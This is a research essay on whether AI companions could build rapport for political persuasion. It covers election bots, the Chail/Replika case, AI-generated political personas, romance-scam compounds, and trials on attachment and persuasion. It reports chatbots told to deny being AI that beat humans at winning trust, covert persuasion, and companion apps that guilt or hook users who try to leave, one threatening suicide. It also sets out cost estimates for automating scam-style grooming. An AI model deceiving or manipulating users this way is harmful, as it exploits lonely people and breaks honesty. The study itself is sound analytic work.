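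*Tinder nightmares* (Gorwa, 2017) reports that the bot sent between 30,000 and 40,000 messages and that Labour won one of the targeted seats, Dudley North, by only 22 votes. If 12 Labour voters there had switched to the runner-up, Labour would have lost. The bot could have decided the seat, but so could a few canvassers, and we can't tell which from the number of messages. To find out, the activists could have messaged a random half of their matches and later asked all the matches whether and how they had voted.

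Labour activists ran a bot again in 2019 and sent about 20,000 messages. Sifted's *Labour activists using Tinder election bots to sway vote* (2019) found the bot's influence "difficult to gauge". Two of the outlet's reporters tried it and received mostly discouraging replies. Some matches asked why they should vote Labour, and the bot had no prepared answer. One of its messages gave the wrong date for the election.

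### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. His main stated reason was revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of people in India. He had spent much of December talking to a Replika companion he called Sarai, and he believed they would be together after his death.

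The judge in *R v Chail*, Hilliard (2023), set out the order of events when he sentenced Chail. Chail conceived the plan in early 2021. He applied for jobs in the armed forces and the defence police, partly to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. Hilliard found that the idea also came before Chail's mental illness, although Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence.

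The chatbot may have strengthened Chail's resolve. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Two of the psychiatrists in the case disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but both were concerned about the chatbot. One thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give him. The other thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

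Yet on 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the chatbot had replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds, changed his mind and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that account. The same relationship may have helped sustain the plan and then stop it. Nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that anyone designed the chatbot to do either.

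Chail had also asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. The chatbot answered that it was a robot "through and through", then told him the next day that their love was real. He still expected to join it after death. Being told that Sarai was a robot had no lasting effect on him, but he was losing touch with reality, and other users may not react as he did. The case is evidence that a companion can reinforce a violent political plan, which is different from giving someone a new political view.

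### AI-generated women with political messages

In 2025 and 2026, people used AI to create personas of attractive women that posted political content on social media. One was "Emily Hart", a nurse and Trump supporter invented by a 22-year-old medical student in India. OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) records the account as an AI incident because it deceived users and made money from them. (MAGA is Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again".) In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, the student, under the name Sam, explains that he wrote captions against immigration and abortion because they attracted attention, although he didn't believe them. He made his money on Fanvue, a subscription site where men paid for nude images and private messages.

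This case has several features of the scam pattern. Subscribers told "Emily" about their loneliness, unhappy marriages and dead parents, and software on the site could write replies based on earlier chats. But shared politics helped create the closeness, which then brought in money, whereas political grooming uses closeness to change someone's politics. The men apparently agreed with her from the start, and when Sam tried a liberal version, it failed. He says he told paying subscribers she was AI-generated, and that a few people who already suspected it promised to keep supporting her because she supported Trump. Sam is the only source for most of this.

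"Jessica Foster", an AI-generated American soldier, gained over a million Instagram followers in four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). Her account led followers to paid adult content. One follower asked why she never replied, so he, at least, had no conversation with her that could build rapport. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found ten accounts using the same method, including hers, with a combined following of nearly three million. None disclosed that its persona was AI-generated. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation, warned in the Inquirer article that such accounts could later spread propaganda. They would already have a large audience that liked them.

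In other cases, the political message seems to have been the main purpose. In December 2025, a Polish TikTok account called "Prawilne Polki" showed AI-generated young women calling for Poland to leave the European Union, as Galka Reczko (2025) reported for Euronews. One video had over 100,000 views. The Polish government said there was "no doubt" that the videos were Russian disinformation. The evidence for this in Brussels Signal's *Polish government calls on Brussels to stop TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2026) is an allegation that the speech contained Russian syntax, which is weak support for such a confident claim.

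During the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, hundreds of videos showed women in Iranian military uniform inviting viewers to Iran, although Iran doesn't allow women in combat roles. The BBC found that the videos followed highly coordinated scripts and that most of the accounts were less than a month old, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*. ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026) reported that the clips had more than 10 million views and that TikTok banned 52 accounts.

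The Polish and Iranian videos used attractive faces to get attention, but they were broadcasts that viewers could watch without exchanging a message. In December 2025, Manor wrote that the use of AI companions to spread disinformation "has yet to take form". The accounts reported since then are consistent with his claim, because they posted their political messages publicly and used any private conversations to make money.

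### Did anyone's views change?

Nobody measured a change of opinion in any of these cases. Follower, view and message counts indicate how many people the content may have reached. Chail had made his plan before he used the chatbot.

Velez and colleagues did measure changes in people's views, but in an experiment. Their chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, for eight weeks and shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation devoted to persuading people on the same issue shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The chatbot was a general assistant, so the experiment didn't test whether a companion people had confided in would have shifted them further.

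## Which stages does automation make cheaper?

A political campaign that spent months on one voter would gain at most one vote, so it could build closeness with voters only if the conversations cost very little. Romance-baiting scams use most of their workers to talk with victims, and the criminals have begun using language models for parts of this work.

### Who does the work in a scam compound

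For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, and most of them were trafficking survivors forced into it. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The team mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that personnel managers confirmed. About 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building, and the rest handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. Once a low-level worker had won a victim's trust, a senior colleague took over. These figures cover a single division and measure headcount rather than wages, but they suggest that most of the labour in this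 crime is scripted text conversation, which language models do well.

Because conversation takes so much time, the workers drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts. If the conversations cost almost nothing, there would be much less reason to drop anyone. This matters for politics because people with no savings can still vote.

From late 2024 the team also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, copying the text back and forth by hand. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access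 to a model. Managers also kept extraction for their most skilled people, since a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust without human help. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI instructed to deny being one.

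Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The request stood in for a scammer asking the victim to join a fake trading platform.

The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI more than the human partners (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 1,000. The gap was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection. It was weaker for reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, and chance is a more plausible explanation there (p = 0.076). The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

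The volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One man described his AI partner as a very good listener who was interested in everything he had to say, and another volunteer called the experience "almost addictive". A few briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they weren't.

The trust result is the more convincing of the two. Every volunteer rated both partners, so the difference can't be due to more trusting people getting the AI. But the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so Gressel and colleagues think they would probably do better than the recruits. The trial therefore shows that an AI can outperform beginners. On the other hand, it ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now well behind the best models.

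The app result is much less certain. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons for installing them. Some volunteers may have found a productivity app more useful. The numbers are also tiny, with only four people installing the human partners' app. A standard exact test gives a 3% probability of a gap this large arising by chance if all four also installed the AI's app, and 18% if none of them did.

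Both partners had also introduced themselves as members of the study team, so a volunteer might have installed the app because it seemed to be part of the study. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has no such reassurance. Nobody in the study was risking money, either.

The study also avoided the problem of getting people to reply, because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day and received a small payment for completing the week. Even so, ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest. The trial is evidence that an AI can win the trust of someone already talking to it, but it can't show how many strangers would start talking or keep talking for two months.

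### How far the criminals have gone since

AI companies can see some of what criminals do with their models, and they publish reports on the accounts they ban. In 2025 these mostly described AI as a writing aid. One of Anthropic's (2025) case studies was a romance scam bot. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot ran on Telegram, had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped scammers write emotionally intelligent messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that criminals were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

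By early 2026, some networks had automated part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men on social media. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Automated replies and human operators then continued the conversation on Telegram. Once the target trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay. The scammers' own messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

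Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most automated case. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users back on social media, because the AI couldn't do either and users took both as proof that the app was genuine. Another model suggested replies for these workers to send.

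These apps didn't need a senior fraudster for the extraction stage. Messages used up an allowance, and users bought more messages with in-app coins, so the apps made money throughout the conversation. The insiders' view that extraction needs a skilled human is probably right when someone is about to transfer their savings, but not when payments are small and routine.

Other networks still depend heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to create personas and translate messages. It also used ChatGPT to make job adverts that offered human "chatters" flights, meals and visas. Staff kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some staff conversations mentioned escape attempts.

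For *Initial Stages of Romance Scams* (2026), the cybersecurity student Faris Azhari saw something similar from the victim's side. He pretended to fall for two scammers on WhatsApp and texted each for about two weeks. Both sent long, polished descriptions of their jobs that looked like pasted scripts. After each moved him to a new number, the writing style changed and the English got worse, which suggested that another person had taken over. A current model would be unlikely to make those mistakes unless told to, so these scammers were probably still using people for the longest stage.

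INTERPOL (2026) warns that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), from Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes criminal use of such agents as still developing. Both can be right, because criminals may not yet use everything that the technology can do. The Europol report says that fraudsters use AI to write scripts for call centres, and voice bots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human takes over.

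INTERPOL also says that fraud using AI is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without it. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports the same ratio for takings rather than profits. Scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million, against $719,000 for the rest, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because a large, well-run operation can more easily afford AI tools and would probably have made more money anyway. The operations with AI links also received about nine times as many transfers per day, which fits the idea that AI helps scammers deal with more people rather than get more out of each one.

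### What a two-month relationship costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Most tokens are input, because the software resends the persona, stored notes and recent messages for every reply.

Suppose a relationship lasts 60 days and the chatbot sends 40 replies a day, about six times the rate in the dating apps. Each reply requires 5,000 tokens of input, and we allow 500 tokens of output, far more than a short message needs, in case the model reasons before it answers. Over the 60 days, the chatbot would use 12 million tokens of input and 1.2 million of output.

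If a human operator spends 45 seconds on each reply, the same relationship takes half an hour a day, or 30 hours in total. One person on a 12-hour shift could keep 24 such relationships going, close to the "dozens" that Gressel and colleagues mention. The labor costs in the table are guesses of $1 an hour for the food, lodging and guards a syndicate provides for a coerced worker, and $15 an hour for a campaign's paid staff. The model prices come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published price lists.

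| Who writes the replies | Price | Cost of one 60-day relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced worker | $1 an hour (assumed) | $30 |
| Paid staff | $15 an hour (assumed) | $450 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, at its 2025 price | $3 input, $15 output per million tokens | $54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 input, $0.50 output | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 input, $10 output | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 input, $50 output | $180 |

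On these assumptions, the insiders were right in 2025, because a coerced worker cost less than the main model in the trial. Since then, the cheapest models have become much cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs half that. A two-month relationship on it costs about as much as a cup of coffee, which is less than a worker would cost even if the syndicate's labour were several times cheaper than the table assumes.

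The comparison could change in either direction. Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-6 models and might lose people a better model would keep. But OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input the model has recently processed, and most of each request repeats the one before. If four-fifths of the input qualified for that discount, Sol's bill would fall by nearly half. The table also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software, which matters when there are only a hundred relationships to spread it over but becomes almost negligible with a million.

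### Reaching people is still expensive

The contact stage includes writing an opening message and getting someone to see it. AI has made the writing almost free and can also supply pictures. *Week 14* (2026), from Switzerland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, reports that romance scammers increasingly use AI-generated images. A model can also reply at any hour, which helps if scammers have as little as 48 hours to hook a target, as the Australian Federal Police's *The 48-hour rom-con* says they may.

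But the message still needs an account to send it and a person to read it. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents for setting up a profile often cost between $70 and $100, far more than two months of conversation on Luna. Some criminals get accounts in bulk from SIM farms, racks of devices that hold thousands of SIM cards. Europol describes one network in Latvia with 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards, which its customers used to create more than 49 million online accounts. Each account is cheap at that scale, but somebody has to buy and transport the cards and house the equipment, and police can seize it all. Police arrested the Latvian group in October 2025.

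OpenAI concluded that targeted adverts were a key driver of engagement in the fake dating agency. Similarly, in political influence operations, the popularity of the account seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none.

### Keeping people, and getting paid

AI has cut the cost of the trust-building stage the most, because that stage is mostly conversation. But a conversation achieves nothing if the other person stops replying, so the cost of each lasting relationship includes a share of the money spent reaching people who lost interest.

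Suppose a campaign spends $5 on adverts for each person who starts talking, and one in ten is still talking after 60 days. Each lasting relationship then costs $50 in adverts and $1.80 in model usage. If one in a hundred of these relationships changes a vote, each changed vote costs about $5,200, compared with $50,000 if paid staff wrote the replies. These rates are invented for illustration. Using Luna instead of paid staff makes the conversation 250 times cheaper but the vote only about ten times cheaper, because the campaign still has to pay for the adverts.

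Automation has helped least with the extraction stage of romance-baiting, but few people worked on that stage even before automation. Political persuasion doesn't end in a bank transfer, so a campaign wouldn't need the senior specialists, the fake trading platform or the money launderers. It might still want human operators for the few targets it hoped to push into donating or leaking documents, since one mistake with them could expose the whole effort.

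### Avoiding detection

A criminal who uses a company's model sends every conversation through that company's servers. To avoid detection, the dating-app studio used resellers and large numbers of throwaway accounts, and it hid features of its apps from app-store reviewers. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. Evasion on that scale takes skilled staff, and the operator has to pay again each time it loses a batch of accounts.

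The conversations may not reveal an operation. Anthropic noted that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the fraud. Gressel and colleagues found that standard content filters missed simulated romance-baiting chats, which look like friendly conversation. An operator could also run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, where no AI company could see the messages or cut off access. The operator would then have to pay for the hardware and would still need accounts on someone else's network to reach people.

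### Why the company that runs the app pays least

The company behind a popular AI companion has already paid most of these costs. Its users came by choice, many have stayed for months, and the app needs no false identities. The company also already pays for the conversations, often out of its users' subscriptions. A political instruction of 200 tokens, which the model would reread before every reply, would add about five cents to the cost of a two-month relationship on Luna. An outside group that puts a character on the same platform also avoids paying for the model, but it has to make the character popular.

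Automation makes political arguments cheaper to write, but it doesn't make a natural opening for them as cheap to find. A model can write an argument about rent control for a fraction of a cent, but if raising the subject unprompted drives users away, the operator loses attention that was expensive to get. A scammer takes that risk once or twice for a large payment, while a political operator would take it with every user for a small chance of changing each one's mind.

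## How attached do people become to AI systems?

Cheap conversation is useful to a political operator only if people grow attached to the chatbot. In the trial based on scammers' manuals, the volunteers who came to trust an AI within a week believed it was a person. People who use AI companions know they are talking to software, which might make them hold back.

Attachment here means an emotional bond that makes someone want to be near a person or chatbot and miss them when they are gone. Dependence means continuing to turn to the chatbot even when getting less out of it than before. Self-disclosure means telling the chatbot private things, which gives its operator a record of what the user fears and wants.

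### A month of weekday conversations

The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers the best evidence on how a chatbot's behaviour affects attachment. In one study, in spring 2025, 2,026 UK adults agreed to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

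All participants used Meta's Llama 3.1, set to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour. A language model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers while it works out its next word. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one warm and one detached, to find another list that makes the model's replies warmer when added to those numbers. They added all of this list for the warmest chatbot and half for a milder one, left it out for the ordinary model, and subtracted half or all of it for the two colder versions. In an earlier check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, and it stayed coherent.

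The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their personal and emotional lives or UK policy. They gave the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations for some participants but not others.

Every Friday, participants rated their attachment from 0 to 100. Separation distress meant sadness that the week's conversations were over, and perceived understanding meant feeling connected and understood. Reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said. Self-disclosure meant feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts. The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones, and it also compares emotional topics with political ones.

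| Measure | Warmer rather than colder chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 pp | +1.9 pp (could be chance) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 pp | +3.5 pp |
| Reliance | +2.7 pp | +8.6 pp |
| Self-disclosure | +2.5 pp | +6.7 pp |

The chatbot's warmth mainly affected how people felt about it, while the topic of conversation had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for emotional support gets both warmth and an emotional topic.

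Despite these differences between groups, overall levels were modest. Average scores for separation distress, perceived understanding and reliance were between 42 and 50, so the typical participant didn't quite agree that they felt attached. Self-disclosure averaged 68 across all versions. People were fairly comfortable confiding in a chatbot whether or not it was friendly, so confiding is a poor sign of attachment.

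Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to half strength and was lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because people found so much feeling from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment. A company could therefore get most of the effect with an ordinary model.

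Some people became much more attached than others. Heavy users of AI scored 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and people who already liked the idea of a sociable AI scored higher still on several measures. Lonelier participants found the chatbot less engaging but were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. These groups seem to respond more to AI in general, since none of them reacted more strongly than others to the combination of warmth and emotional topics.

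People may misreport their feelings, so the trial also measured their behavior. On the last day, participants learned that the servers would shut down and that they could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra. Among those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it once. But the warmer chatbots didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones overall, so this test only partly supports the questionnaire results. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, or out of curiosity about how a cold chatbot would reply.

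### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, but separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots.

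Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 19%. Another 13% liked the chatbot more but missed it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but missed it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people want something more while liking it less.

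This dependency pattern was most common among people who had emotional conversations with a warmer chatbot, the combination closest to a real companion. The researchers estimated that for every 12 people given this combination rather than political conversations with a colder chatbot, one extra person would show the pattern, a difference of about 8.3 percentage points. The odds of showing it were 1.63 times as high in the companion group. Both figures fit shares of roughly 26% in the companion group and 18% in the other, in which case about two-thirds of the people with the pattern in the companion group would have shown it anyway.

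The "one in 12" figure is the share of people who showed a dependency pattern in an exploratory analysis, not a rate of addiction. The analysis counted only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point had the pattern. The sadness question also changed its meaning during the trial. In the first week, the end of the conversations meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant losing the chatbot for good. Most of the rise in separation distress came in that final week, and people who felt it only when they were about to lose the chatbot may not have been dependent on it.

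After a month of conversations, people who had used a warmer chatbot were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and emotional conversations added 7.4 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. But participants were paid to come back, so the trial can't show how many would have kept talking by choice.

### Time matters more than memory

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving a chatbot a memory of its users made little difference to how attached they became, though most of them noticed the memory. People also thought the warmer chatbots remembered more about them, even when those chatbots had no memory.

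Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this question directly in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, one received summaries of the earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a long survey the user had filled in beforehand.

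People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, and closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. They also described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate, whichever version they used. The team reports that closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session. That standard deviation leaves out lasting differences between people, which makes the rise look larger than it would against the full spread of answers.

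People may have revealed more to the chatbot that had a memory. The researchers counted disclosures in the messages and found that the number rose faster with that chatbot, although its users didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. They might have been revealing more than they realised. This result was also exploratory, and the difference in the average count, 3.3 against 3.0, narrowly missed statistical significance.

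By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people. If that lasted, it would resemble how scam victims lose interest in others as they become absorbed in the relationship with the scammer. But Akbulut and colleagues had no control group that answered the same questions for a week without using a chatbot. The topic also changed every day, and some topics may have led to more intimate conversations.

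Closeness rose over five days in one trial, while feelings of connection and understanding fell over four weeks in the other. Closeness may build quickly and then fade. Kirk and colleagues took their first measurement at the end of the first week, so they would have missed an early rise. Differences between the chatbots and topics could also explain the difference in results.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

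In both trials, researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. Companies that sell AI companions have a reason to keep users talking, because they earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and read all 1,200 replies.

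On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics they had found. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or a manipulative one, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

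| How the companion replied to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the user was leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implied that leaving would hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressed for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinted at something the user would miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
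| Described holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Carried on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Chatbot replies that hinted at something the user would miss kept people longest, and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. People most disliked replies in which the chatbot acted hurt or tried to hold them back, and these were less effective at keeping them. A company that tested different messages and kept the most effective would therefore end up with the tactic users were least likely to object to.

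The paper reports that these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that is a count of messages, and people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer. They stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because of enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

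These effects did not require attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues have shown how a companion can hold someone's attention, but not that it can make an argument more convincing.

The audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. A company might have instructed its model to discourage people from leaving, or the model might have learned to do so in training. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters, whose creators might have intended them to give possessive replies.

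### Young adults who dated an AI

We can learn little about a year-long relationship from a fifteen-minute conversation between strangers. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI at around 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Some had used companion apps, while others had dated general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

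Several users said that the AI had pushed for a closer relationship. One woman's companion thanked her as its "human partner" at the end of an essay, and when she asked what it meant, it invited her to begin a romance. Companions also agreed with nearly everything users said. When one woman said she gave up easily when things got hard, hers replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Although she was asking about her own life, a political operator would want users to develop the same trust and reliance.

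Companions also expressed needs of their own. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject and asked what was worrying it. Carter found romance scammers using the same reversal of roles. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that companions appeal to both people's urge to look after someone and their need for comfort, which few other objects of attachment do.

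That may also explain why needy replies had so little effect in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. Guilt usually depends on an existing bond, and their participants had used the chatbot for only about 15 minutes, while most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had used theirs for months.

Some relationships became unpleasant. One woman's companion, a character another user had created, criticised her clothes, and it threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another woman began calling her real boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion responded badly to the truth. A third found that arguments with her companion used up her free messages, so she had to pay to reconcile with it.

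Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. The interviews are good evidence of how the companions behaved, but they can't establish what the companies intended. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships. These people have probably had more intense experiences than most users.

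Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posters described guilt, obligation and grief over chatbot companions that they knew were artificial. Knowing that a chatbot is artificial therefore doesn't reliably prevent these feelings. The posts can't show how common the feelings are, because the team had searched for posts about attachment and distress.

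Attachment can also make a chatbot's failures hurt more. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant told a companion chatbot about a wife's affair, and it replied by asking for the participant's name. People who had confided a lot were especially likely to be upset when a reply failed them in this way. Participants in the study also came to treat their companions' judgement and advice as reliable.

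### Attachment and political views

The published results of these studies don't show whether attachment changes anyone's politics. Akbulut and colleagues asked about relationship advice, De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed, and the interviews were about romance.

In the conversations about UK policy, Kirk and colleagues instructed the chatbot to argue for each proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Once a week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have kept these results for a separate paper. The results could show whether people find the same argument more convincing when it comes from a warmer chatbot, although making the chatbot warmer also made it agree with people more readily. On a standard test of flattery, its score rose from 37% at a very cold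 setting to 89% at a very warm one. This might make it less persuasive, even if people like it more.

In the trial, one group confided in the chatbot and the other debated policy with it, so no participant heard political arguments from a chatbot they had spent weeks confiding in.

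## Does rapport make political persuasion stronger?

People can like a chatbot without believing what it says about rent control. Researchers have mostly tested one element of rapport at a time, varying how well a persuader listens, how warm it sounds, how much it has in common with the listener, or how much it knows about them. Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single conversation. An unfamiliar chatbot can already change people's minds in a few minutes, so rapport makes persuasion stronger only if it adds to that effect.

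### What a chatbot can do in nine minutes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated their agreement again. They received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

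A conversation moved people an average of 9.4 percentage points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

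Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign adverts on two American issues, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A chatbot raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points (pp), compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advert in an earlier study. These figures look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they count people who crossed into support, which can take only a small change of mind, from "neutral" to "agree".

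The comparison with adverts isn't quite fair, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words and people had to reply to them. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time and material. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that chatbots are about as persuasive as humans in general, but they had only a small number of studies to combine.

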